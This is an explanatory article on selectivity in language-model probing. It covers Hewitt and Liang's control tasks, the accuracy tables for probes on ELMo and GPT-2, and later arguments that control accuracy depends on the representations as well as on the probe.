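# Selectivity as a measure of stored knowledge in language model probing

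## What does a probe measure, and why is its accuracy ambiguous?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher runs text through a trained language model, records the vectors that the model computes for each word, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the word from its vector, such as its part of speech or tense. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the vectors carry the property. The method dates to about 2015, according to Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), and researchers have since applied it to many models and properties.

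A probe can score well by learning facts about individual words from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity as a check on this. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels attached to words. Whether selectivity can also show how the language model itself stores its knowledge of words is a separate and harder question.

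### From a sentence to vectors

A program called a tokenizer splits text into subword tokens before a language model processes it. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the sentence and outputs a new vector for every token. The vector for a word at a given layer is the word's representation at that layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) worked with representations of 768 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. When a word spanned several tokens, they used the last token's vector to represent the whole word.

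Their paper starts with the words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped*, which are enough to define the remaining terms. Each is a word form, meaning a distinct spelling. In "She walked home and he walked to work", the form *walked* has two occurrences. *Walk* and *walked* are forms of one lexeme, the underlying word that a dictionary lists under its base form. *Walked* and *jumped* belong to different lexemes but share an inflectional feature, the past tense. Li and Subramani ask whether models group words by lexeme (*walk* with *walked*) or by inflection (*walked* with *jumped*). The lookup table assigns both occurrences of *walked* the same vector, but their representations differ in later layers because the neighbouring words differ.

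### Training and testing a probe

To probe a model for tense, for example, a researcher takes sentences in which annotators have marked the tense of each verb, runs them through the model, and stores each verb's representation with its label. The probe is then trained to predict the labels from the representations, while the model's weights stay fixed. In Belinkov's notation, the model is a function $f$, its representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe is a second function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted label. The probe's accuracy depends on $g$ and the labelled examples as well as on $f$, which makes it ambiguous.

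Simple probes are linear. For a representation $h$, a linear probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the label with the highest score wins. An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts at least one hidden layer in between. With one such layer, and leaving out the constants, it computes

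$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h))$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. That small step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture. Researchers who favour linear probes want to find information that is easy to get at. The argument for MLP probes is that a model may encode a useful property non-linearly, in which case a linear probe would miss it.

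The MLP probe's extra power can mislead, though. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of the two kinds of probe on part-of-speech tagging. The MLP probe often labeled singular proper nouns ending in *-s* as plural, such as *Systems* in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probe made this error much less often. They hypothesize that the MLP probe detects signs of plurality and signs of being a proper noun separately, then combines them into a fine distinction. If so, the probe partly constructs that distinction itself.

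Any probe has to be tested on examples outside its training data, because fitting the training data is easy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes ranked the right answer among their top ten predictions on at least 95% of their training examples. On the test examples, 426 of those 591 did so less than 10% of the time.

### Two explanations for one score

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have read good scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", or of the property's "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words precisely.

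The tense probe may score well for two reasons. The model may give past-tense verbs a shared feature, so that one weighted sum separates *walked* and *jumped* from *walk* and *jump* and would do the same for verbs outside the training data. Or each representation may identify its word form, and the probe may have learned from its labels that *walked* is past, *went* is past, and so on. In that case the tense information comes from the annotators, and the model supplies only the identity of the word. The accuracy can be the same either way. Most real probes presumably do some of both, so the practical question is how much of a score each explanation accounts for.

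*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Stanford NLP's plain-language companion to Hewitt and Liang's paper from the same group, compares a language model to a camera. One can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise them. Similarly, if a model's representation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn from it anything that it could have learned from the sentence itself, so the probe's success is very little evidence of what the model has worked out.

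The companion piece also uses a toy example to show how the error arises. In it, a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the model's representations contain only two symbols, M and N, and don't distinguish R from S. A probe trained on these representations can't distinguish R from S either, and its errors show what the model is missing. If the representations also include each word's identity, the probe can learn from its labelled data which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises and no longer shows that the model itself doesn't distinguish them.

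A probe can take this route only if word identity is easy to recover from real representations, which it generally is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that a linear probe can easily read word identity from the residual stream, the running sum of activations to which each layer adds its output. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its representation at each layer. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. By that measure, a high score on some other property is most suspect when it comes from an early layer. Researchers still check for this problem. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*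 (2026) runs its part-of-speech probe a second time with a random tag for every word form, to estimate how much of the original score memorisation could explain.

Before control tasks, researchers commonly compared a probe's accuracy with a baseline. They trained the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, or on non-contextual embeddings, which give a word form the same vector in every sentence, and measured the difference in accuracy. These baselines help interpret a probe's accuracy, but they do not directly measure how much the probe can do on its own.

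### Why held-out examples do not settle the matter

Testing on held-out examples looks like a cure for memorisation. Whether it works depends on what the researcher holds out.

If "She walked home" is in the training data and "They walked out" is in the test data, a probe that has learned only a table from word forms to labels will correctly label the new occurrence of *walked* as past. The table fails only on forms that are missing from it and on forms that take more than one label, such as *walk*, which can be a singular noun or the base form of a verb. A great many English words take only one label. Testing on new occurrences can therefore detect a probe that has memorised particular sentences, but not one that has memorised the labels of words.

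Most test words in Li and Subramani's English data should have a form that the probe saw in training. The data contain 54,816 occurrences of 11,720 word forms, between four and five per form on average. Li and Subramani put 70% of the occurrences in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, balancing the sets only for inflection label. A form that occurs once has a one-in-five chance of landing in the test set, where it is new to the probe. A form that occurs more often contributes fewer new test words on average, because at least one of its occurrences usually falls in the training set. As a rough bound, a random split should therefore leave at most about 2,340 of the roughly 10,960 test occurrences with an unseen form. The probe could already have learned a label for the forms of at least 79% of the test words, and the true share is probably higher.

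Hewitt and Liang give the general relation. If a fraction $p$ of the test occurrences have forms that also occur in training, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, then a perfect table from forms to labels scores

$$p + (1-p)\,c$$

on any task where the label depends on the form alone. In their own data, from a standard corpus of annotated English called the Penn Treebank, $p$ must be very high. One of their MLP probes reached 94.1% accuracy on labels that they had drawn at random for each word form, and no probe could do that without having come across nearly all of those forms in training.

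The alternative is to split by word form, so that no form appears in both the training and test data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where they trained linear probes to predict from a representation how many times a given letter occurs in a word. A memorised table of the training words and their letter counts would have no entry for any test word. They argue that the split therefore prevents memorisation by construction, so they need no control task. Results from *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* support this reasoning for n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. When the training and test data contained different n-grams, probes trained on arbitrary labels did worse on the test data than always guessing the average.

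The 426 failures in *Steerable but Not Decodable* fit the same pattern. A task such as naming a country's capital had about 50 distinct inputs. About ten of these appeared only in the test set, each in eight differently worded prompts. If the same countries had appeared in both the training and test sets under different prompts, a probe could have passed by memorising a list of capitals.

### What "stored" can mean

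The words "stored" and "memorised" slide easily from the probe to the model, and three different situations hide behind them.

One explanation for a probe's accuracy is probe memorisation, in which the probe learns a label for each word from its training data. The probe stores these labels in its own weights, so the model need never have contained them.

Information can also be present in an activation. It is decodable there if a given probe can recover it, whether or not the model uses it. For example, the identity of *walked* is decodable from the word's representation in a particular sentence if a probe can tell from that representation which word it is. Activations last only while the model is processing the text, and they can carry a word's identity simply because the word was in the input.

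In model memorisation, by contrast, the model holds item-specific information in its own weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The clearest example is the embedding table at the bottom of the network, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and which Rizwan and colleagues call a "learned lookup table". The fact that *went* is a form of *go* would be another candidate, since no regular spelling rule turns *go* into *went*.

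If we give the word *walked* the arbitrary label 17 and train a probe to predict it, the probe recognises the word from the model's activation and stores the label in its own weights. The model's weights don't contain the label, and the probe's success doesn't show what they do contain about *walked*. Probing works with activations and the probe's weights, so any conclusion about the model's weights is an inference.

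The claim at issue is that selectivity can distinguish stored words from learned rules. Li and Subramani conclude from it that language models encode inflection through "generalizable abstractions" but rely "predominantly on memorization" for lexical identity (which lexeme a word belongs to). Roughly, the reasoning is that if a probe predicts real labels much better than arbitrary ones, the representations must contain some regularity that holds across many words, as the ending *-ed* does for the English past tense. If it predicts the real labels hardly any better, there is no such regularity, and the model must store the information word by word. Both steps infer how the model has organised what it knows from a difference between two probe accuracies.

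## How is selectivity calculated, and what did it first show?

Hewitt and Liang built a companion task to gauge how much of a probe's score memorisation could explain. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising words. They presented it in November 2019 at EMNLP-IJCNLP, a conference on natural language processing, and tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo uses recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time in both directions, whereas today's large models are transformers.

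### A task that only memorisation can solve

A control task needs structure and randomness. Structure means that a word's label depends only on its form, so *walked* has the same label in every sentence. Randomness means that the label for each word form is drawn independently at random.

Because the labels in a control task are random, no language model can have learned them in advance, and a probe cannot infer the label of *jumped* from that of *walked*. The model can contribute at most the identity of the word. The task is learnable because each word form keeps the same label, so a probe that memorises the label can use it whenever the form appears again. If every occurrence had a fresh random label, a large enough probe could still fit its training data, but it could only guess on held-out text. Zhang and colleagues used random labels of that kind in 2017 to show that neural networks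 can fit pure noise.

The part-of-speech version uses the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, such as NN for a singular noun and VBD for a past-tense verb. Let $V$ be the set of word forms in the corpus. For each form $v$ in $V$, the researcher draws a control behaviour $C(v)$, which here is simply a number from 1 to 45. The control task then labels a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ word by word:

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

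Suppose the draws give $C(\textit{she}) = 4$, $C(\textit{walked}) = 17$ and $C(\textit{home}) = 17$. The correct labels for "She walked home" are then 4, 17, 17. *Walked* and *home* share a label only by chance, so a probe has to learn each word's label separately.

Hewitt and Liang drew each of the 45 labels with a probability equal to the corresponding tag's frequency in the corpus, though they say the exact distribution isn't crucial. This keeps each label about equally common in the two tasks, so that always guessing the most common label earns a similar score on both. The match is only approximate because each word form's label is drawn only once, and a handful of forms such as *the* make up a large share of any English text, so a single draw can noticeably change how common a label is.

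Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task also removes the ambiguity found in real tagging. A real tagger has to look at the sentence to decide whether *love* is a noun or a verb, but a control task gives *love* the same label every time.

The other control task accompanies dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root points to its head, the word that it depends on grammatically. In "She walked home", *She* points to *walked*. The probe has to predict the position of each word's head. A random position would not work as a control label, since the twelfth word doesn't exist in a three-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word form one of three behaviours, with equal probability:

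- attach to itself
- attach to the first word of the sentence
- attach to the last word of the sentence

If *home* is randomly assigned "first", its correct head is the first word of every sentence where it appears. The resulting arrows rarely form a proper tree, which is acceptable because the real task also scores each prediction separately and does not require a tree.

### The formula and the ceiling

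Selectivity is a subtraction:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The two accuracies come from separately trained probes that have the same design and receive the same representations. One is trained on the real labels and the other on the random ones. Selectivity therefore describes what Stanford NLP's companion piece calls "a probe family for a given representation".

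To judge whether a control accuracy is high, we compare it with the ceiling, which is the score of the perfect lookup table described earlier. For words missing from the table, Pimentel and colleagues have it guess the most common label. If 5% of test occurrences have unseen forms and the most common label is correct for 20% of those, the table is wrong on the other 80%, and its score is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, or 96%. No probe can be expected to beat this, because nothing about an unseen form indicates its label.

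For real English text the ceiling is similar. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* gives word counts for the usual tagging split of the Penn Treebank. Of the 131,768 words in the development set (a held-out portion that researchers use while building a system), 4,467 (3.4%) do not occur in the training set. A lookup table that guessed wrong on all of those words would still score 96.6% on a control task. Hewitt and Liang divided the corpus slightly differently, but their ceiling should be close.

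Two hypothetical probes, A and B, both have 95% accuracy on the real task in the 96% example, but A scores 65% on the control task and B scores 93%.

| Invented probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 65 | 30 |
| B | 95 | 93 | 2 |

Probe B can store arbitrary labels for nearly every word it has seen. It could have reached 95% on the real task using only the identity of each word, so its real accuracy is weak evidence about the representations. Probe A is preferable because it does just as well on the real labels despite being much worse at storing arbitrary ones, which means something about the real labels must make them easier to learn from these representations.

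Probe A's control score shows how much a probe of this design can memorise when it has no alternative. It may memorise far less on the real task, where it does have one, so A's figures can't be read as 65 points memorised and 30 points due to the model. For the same reason, probe B's low selectivity shows that it could have reached 95% by memorising, but leaves open whether it did.

Zero has no special meaning on the scale either. In this example, a probe with 95% real accuracy could have a selectivity anywhere from $-1$, if it matches the lookup table on the control task, to 75, if it can only guess the most common control label. A pure lookup table would usually have negative selectivity. Suppose one in ten test occurrences of familiar forms has a tag other than the form's usual one, as *love* does when it is a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. The table then scores $0.95 \times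 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 86.5\%$ on the real task. It still scores 96% on the control task, where forms are never ambiguous, so its selectivity is $-9.5$.

### Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank and reported accuracy on its development set. The representations came from the first of ELMo's two recurrent layers, which earlier work had found to be the most useful across a range of tasks. They compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2). By default each hidden layer had 1,000 units, a common size at the time.

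The table gives their results in per cent, first with these defaults, then with dropout (a standard training technique explained in the next subsections), and finally with settings they picked by hand to raise selectivity. Because of rounding, a few selectivities are 0.1 higher or lower than the subtraction gives.

| Setting | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
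| Default | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Hand-picked | Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default linear and MLP-1 probes are practically tied on the real task, but MLP-1 scores more than 21 points higher on the control task. It gets within about four points of a perfect lookup table's score there, so it has the capacity to memorise almost everything. Hewitt and Liang suggest that MLP-1's extra tenth of a point on the real task may come from the probe's own power rather than from anything in ELMo. The linear probe can memorise too, scoring 71.2% on 45 arbitrary labels using only weighted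 sums.

All nine real accuracies lie between 97.0 and 97.5, while the control accuracies run from 64.0 to 94.1. Selectivity in this experiment is therefore very nearly 97 minus the control accuracy, and almost all the differences in selectivity between probes come from how well they memorise. Accuracy on the real task has little room to improve. Manning reports that dedicated taggers also levelled off at about 97.3%, and in a sample of 100 of their remaining errors, he attributed 43.5% to wrong or inconsistent annotations. A researcher can therefore weaken a tagging probe considerably and hardly change its real accuracy, though we shouldn't expect that to hold for every property.

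### Dependency edges and negative selectivity

To predict a word's head, a probe has to compare that word with every word in the sentence. The simplest version is a bilinear probe. If $h_i$ is the representation of the word in question and $h_j$ that of a candidate head, it computes a score

$$h_j^{\top} A\, h_i$$

for each candidate $j$, where $A$ is a matrix of learned weights, and picks the candidate with the highest score. The MLP probes instead take the two representations side by side and pass them through one or two hidden layers to get the score.

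| Setting | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Bilinear | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Bilinear | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
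| Hand-picked | MLP-2 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The original paper's running text lists a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for the default MLP-2, but in the paper's table both figures belong to the probes trained with dropout. This error exaggerates the default bilinear probe's advantage over the MLPs, which is five to seven points in the table rather than fifteen to seventeen. Hewitt and Liang consider high selectivity without tuning an advantage of linear and bilinear probes. The table supports this well for the linear probe but rather weakly for the bilinear one.

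The MLPs also have a larger advantage here than in tagging. With default settings, they beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 and 4.9 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP for this task while adjusting its settings for selectivity.

MLP-1's selectivity of −0.7 means it learned arbitrary attachments slightly better than real ones, probably because real language is ambiguous. In the control task, whether a word attaches to the first word, the last word or itself depends only on its form. In the real task, the head of a word like *in* may be two words back in one sentence and seven in the next, and the probe has to use the sentence to find it. A probe that is good at recognising words but only fairly good at syntax will therefore do better on the control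 task. The effect grows when the representations contain less syntax. When Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained recurrent network, selectivity was −4.3 for the bilinear probe and −9.0 for MLP-1.

This also limits what low selectivity can mean for dependency edges. For tagging, low selectivity suggests that the probe may have memorized a table from words to tags. But a table from single words to head positions could not give MLP-1's 92.3% accuracy on real heads, because those positions change from sentence to sentence. MLP-1 must be using something about the sentence, or at least about which pairs of words tend to go together, even though its selectivity is below zero.

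The selectivities of the two tasks are also not on a common scale. To solve the dependency control task, a probe has to remember one of three behaviours for each word form and find the first and last words of the sentence. The tagging control task requires it to remember one of 45 labels for each form. We therefore can't tell which probe memorises less by comparing a selectivity of 6.6 on dependency edges with one of 4.5 on tagging.

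Even within a task, small differences should be read with caution. A second table in the paper repeats the default MLP-1 and bilinear probes on the same ELMo layer, with slightly different results. It lists a selectivity of −1.0 for MLP-1 and 6.7 for the bilinear probe, and it puts the bilinear probe's real accuracy at 89.7, compared with 89.0 in the first table. The paper gives no margins of error, so gaps of a few tenths of a point, such as the one between the two default MLPs on tagging, are best ignored.

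### Which restraints made probes more selective

Researchers already agreed in 2019 that a probe should not be too complex, but nobody had systematically tested ways to limit that complexity. Hewitt and Liang tested five. Three of them produced probes with high accuracy on the real task and higher selectivity, but each did so only within a narrow range of settings.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for the MLPs. Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to ten raised its selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its real accuracy by 0.1 points. For dependency edges, the useful size was about 50 units. The equivalent for a linear probe is to limit the rank of its weight matrix. Limiting it to rank 10, so that all 45 label scores have to be combinations of the same ten weighted sums, raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes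 with hundreds of hidden units are much larger than tagging requires.

These results allow a comparison that the paper doesn't draw. According to the caption of its table, the hand-picked linear probe and the hand-picked MLP-1 both squeeze each representation through ten numbers. They have almost exactly the same number of weights, and differ essentially in the ReLU step between the two matrices. Yet the MLP scores 80.6% on the control task and the linear probe 64.0%. If the caption is right, the non-linear step alone accounts for almost 17 points of memorisation, and counting a probe's weights is a poor guide to what it can memorise. (The running text gives the MLP 45 units, in which case the comparison is less clean.)

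Cutting the training data also raised selectivity on tagging. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 4,000 and on 400 sentences, reasoning that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. Some of the gain, however, arises because a smaller training set contains fewer word forms, which leaves more test words unseen and lowers the control task's ceiling. Selectivity would therefore rise even if the probe memorised every word it was shown. On dependency edges, less data significantly lowered accuracy on the real task, so the method was of little use there.

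Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights during training. At the right strength, it produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges. There, a setting of 0.1 raised MLP-1's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3 to 90.5, a larger drop than any probe had on tagging. The right strength was hard to guess beforehand.

The two other methods were less reliable. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, made little difference on tagging but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges. Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It switches off a random share of a network's inputs and hidden units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Surprisingly, it slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging, from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4.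 But it helped the linear probe and greatly helped the bilinear probe.

Dropout's failure on the MLPs makes sense because researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A probe that has memorised word labels has little such gap, since most words in the test data also occur in training. More generally, Hewitt and Liang note that restraining a probe until it generalises well is not enough to make it selective.

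They also write that the right choice of probe gives considerably higher selectivity than dropout "in all cases". Their table supports this for the linear probe and all the MLPs, but not for the bilinear probe. The hand-picked bilinear probe has a selectivity of 7.9, less than half of what the same probe achieved with dropout, and its real accuracy is only 0.6 points better. A smaller concern is that they report results on the development set. If they also hand-picked the settings there, the figures for the chosen probes are slightly optimistic, though that could hardly produce a jump of 12 points.

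### What the two kinds of probe got wrong

If a selective probe reflects the representations more faithfully, it might make different mistakes. To test this, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on tagging with default settings, pooled the results of each group, and examined the confusions by hand.

The MLP probes were marginally better on many tags. Their biggest advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns in front of another noun. In "rental equipment", for instance, the annotators and the MLP probes tagged *rental* as an adjective, while the linear probes tagged it as a noun. The distinction is subtle because English nouns can also modify other nouns freely. The linear probes did better on singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in the earlier example and the company name *Dataproducts*.

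Hewitt and Liang tentatively suggest that the *-s* errors show a less selective probe giving a less faithful picture. They suspect that combining signals caused these errors, but it could also explain why the MLP probes got *rental* right, and the MLP probes made slightly fewer mistakes overall. Pimentel and colleagues therefore take the same errors as a reason to use the most accurate probe available.

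The *-s* errors are also an odd illustration of memorisation, because a probe that tags *Dataproducts* as plural has applied a pattern too widely rather than recalled a stored label for the word. The errors may well show that the MLP is more expressive than the linear probe, but the control task measures only one use of that expressiveness, which is storing arbitrary labels for words.

### What Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity for

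Hewitt and Liang recommend using selectivity to design probes and to put their accuracy in context. When probes have similar accuracy on the real task, they recommend choosing the more selective one. Reporting selectivity also lets a reader who sees 97.3% accuracy know that the same kind of probe reached 92.8% on random labels. They suggest using selectivity alongside the older comparison with untrained networks.

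Both jobs reflect Hewitt and Liang's view of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Alain and Bengio, who were among the first to probe the intermediate layers of deep networks, had compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a model. Stanford NLP's companion piece explains that, on Hewitt and Liang's view, a successful probing result shows only that a representation has features that predict a property, that a specific family of functions can use them after a specific kind of training, that they carry over to held-out examples, and that they beat a baseline. The control task helps with the claim about the family of functions.

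The authors were similarly careful when they used selectivity to question an accepted ranking of ELMo's layers. In the companion piece, they stress that the new figures "merely" reopened the question and did not confirm their alternative explanation.

The method has changed little since. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) gave each word form in a collection of African-language texts a random tag, drawn from the real distribution of tags, and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven language models. Selectivity was positive at every layer for five of their six languages. The exception was Igbo, on which taggers had also done worse in earlier work. They found the method doesn't suit every property. The topic of a news article is a label for the whole text, so there is no word form to attach a random label to. The names of people and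 places often span several words, and it was not obvious how to extend the control task to them. For both properties, Aduah and Meyer used comparisons with untrained networks instead.

Claims about what selectivity shows have grown more than the method has changed. Aduah and Meyer write that selectivity "isolates the contribution of model-encoded linguistic knowledge", as though the subtraction removed the probe's contribution and left only the model's. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list control-task baselines among the standards a probing study should meet. They say high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". They are more cautious about low selectivity, which they say leaves open whether the probe has exploited something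 irrelevant. Hewitt and Liang themselves draw conclusions about how to choose a probe and how far to trust its accuracy, but not about what a model's weights store.

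## Does the control task measure the probe alone?

Control accuracy is evidence about a probe only if it is due to the probe. But it also depends on the vectors, because a probe has to identify *walked* from its vector before it can give the word its label of 17. Hewitt and Liang write that a control task "can only be learned by the probe itself", which is plainly right about the labels but not about identifying the words.

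A linear probe's accuracy on the control task can fall anywhere from the guessing rate to the ceiling, depending only on the representation. If the representation is the same vector for every word, no probe can tell words apart, and the best it can do is guess the most common control label. Suppose instead that the representation has one position per word form, with a 1 at the current word's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a linear probe's matrix $A$ picks out a single column of $A$, so the probe can store each word's label in that word's column and match a perfect lookup table. Real representations lie somewhere between these two cases.

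### The same probe on three representations

Hewitt and Liang's results show the effect. They ran the same default probes on both recurrent layers of ELMo and on a baseline called Proj0. Proj0 passes ELMo's trained word vectors, which ELMo computes from each word's letters alone, through a recurrent network with random weights. This network mixes in the neighbouring words but has learned nothing about language from context. The paper lists accuracy on the real task and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives the control accuracy.

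| Task and probe | Representation | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | Proj0 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
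| | ELMo layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| | ELMo layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | Proj0 | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| | ELMo layer 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| | ELMo layer 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

If $R$ is real accuracy and $C$ is control accuracy, the change in selectivity from one representation to another is

$$\Delta S = \Delta R - \Delta C$$

From Proj0 to ELMo's second layer, the linear tagging probe's selectivity rises by $0.3 - (-10.5) = 10.8$ points, almost entirely because control accuracy drops. Between the two ELMo layers, selectivity rises by $-0.6 - (-6.0) = 5.4$ points even though the probe tags slightly worse. The probe's design is the same throughout. It scores lower on the control task because individual words have become harder to recognise.

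Dependency edges behave differently. Between Proj0 and ELMo's first layer, the bilinear probe's real accuracy rises by 9.8 points and its control accuracy falls by only 1.2, so most of the gain in selectivity reflects better syntax. Between the first and second layers, both accuracies drop by about five points and the drops nearly cancel. Anyone who saw only the selectivities, 6.7 and 6.2, would miss that the probe on the second layer gets five more heads wrong in every hundred. (Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer is more selective with every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear probe is a small exception.)

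Earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang offer another explanation. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe there may get more help from word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang use the same reasoning to defend the second layer against Proj0. The two have nearly the same real accuracy, which might suggest that ELMo's second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. They argue that probes on the second layer are unable to rely on word identity as they can with Proj0, so they must be using something that ELMo learned. "Unable" is too strong, since the linear probe still recalls an arbitrary label for 65.2% of words in that layer and MLP-1 for 88.2%. But probes do seem less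 able to rely on word identity there than with Proj0. Hewitt and Liang cite independent support from Zhang and Bowman, who in 2018 trained probes to predict nearby words and found word identity easiest to recover from untrained networks.

All of this treats control accuracy as a measure of the representation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe learns the control task by itself.

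### Random labels on a random model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the premise directly in *Probing via Prompting*, after a control task had contradicted their other results. They wanted a method that learns as little as possible on its own, so they replaced the separate classifier with the language model itself, a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For part-of-speech tagging, the input is the sentence, a separator, the word to tag and an end marker. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from a vocabulary that includes one extra token for each tag. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors in front of the input, which steers the model towards the right tag.

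Li and colleagues compared prompting with a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer and an MLP probe on a learned mixture of its layers. As a baseline, they reset all GPT-2's weights to random values. On the trained model, prompting was the most accurate method in all five tasks. On the random model, it did barely better, if at all, than always guessing the most common label, while the other two probes clearly beat that guess in four tasks. They concluded that prompting learns very little by itself and is the most selective of the three methods.

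They then built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag.

| Model | Method | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| | MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| | MLP | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Li and colleagues found that prompting was the least selective method on the trained model, the opposite of what they had just concluded. They traced the contradiction to the assumption that the probe alone accounts for control accuracy. If it did, each method should learn the control task about equally well from any model. But control accuracy was lower on the random model than on the trained one, by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe. They concluded that control accuracy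 depends essentially on the representations as well as on the probe.

The change in ranking is even more informative than the drops. Of the three methods, prompting learns arbitrary labels best on the trained model and worst on the random one, so no single number can describe how well it memorises. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix steers what a trained model already does, and that the noise in a random model interferes with this. The prompt also repeats the word just before the answer, which probably helps a trained model identify the word.

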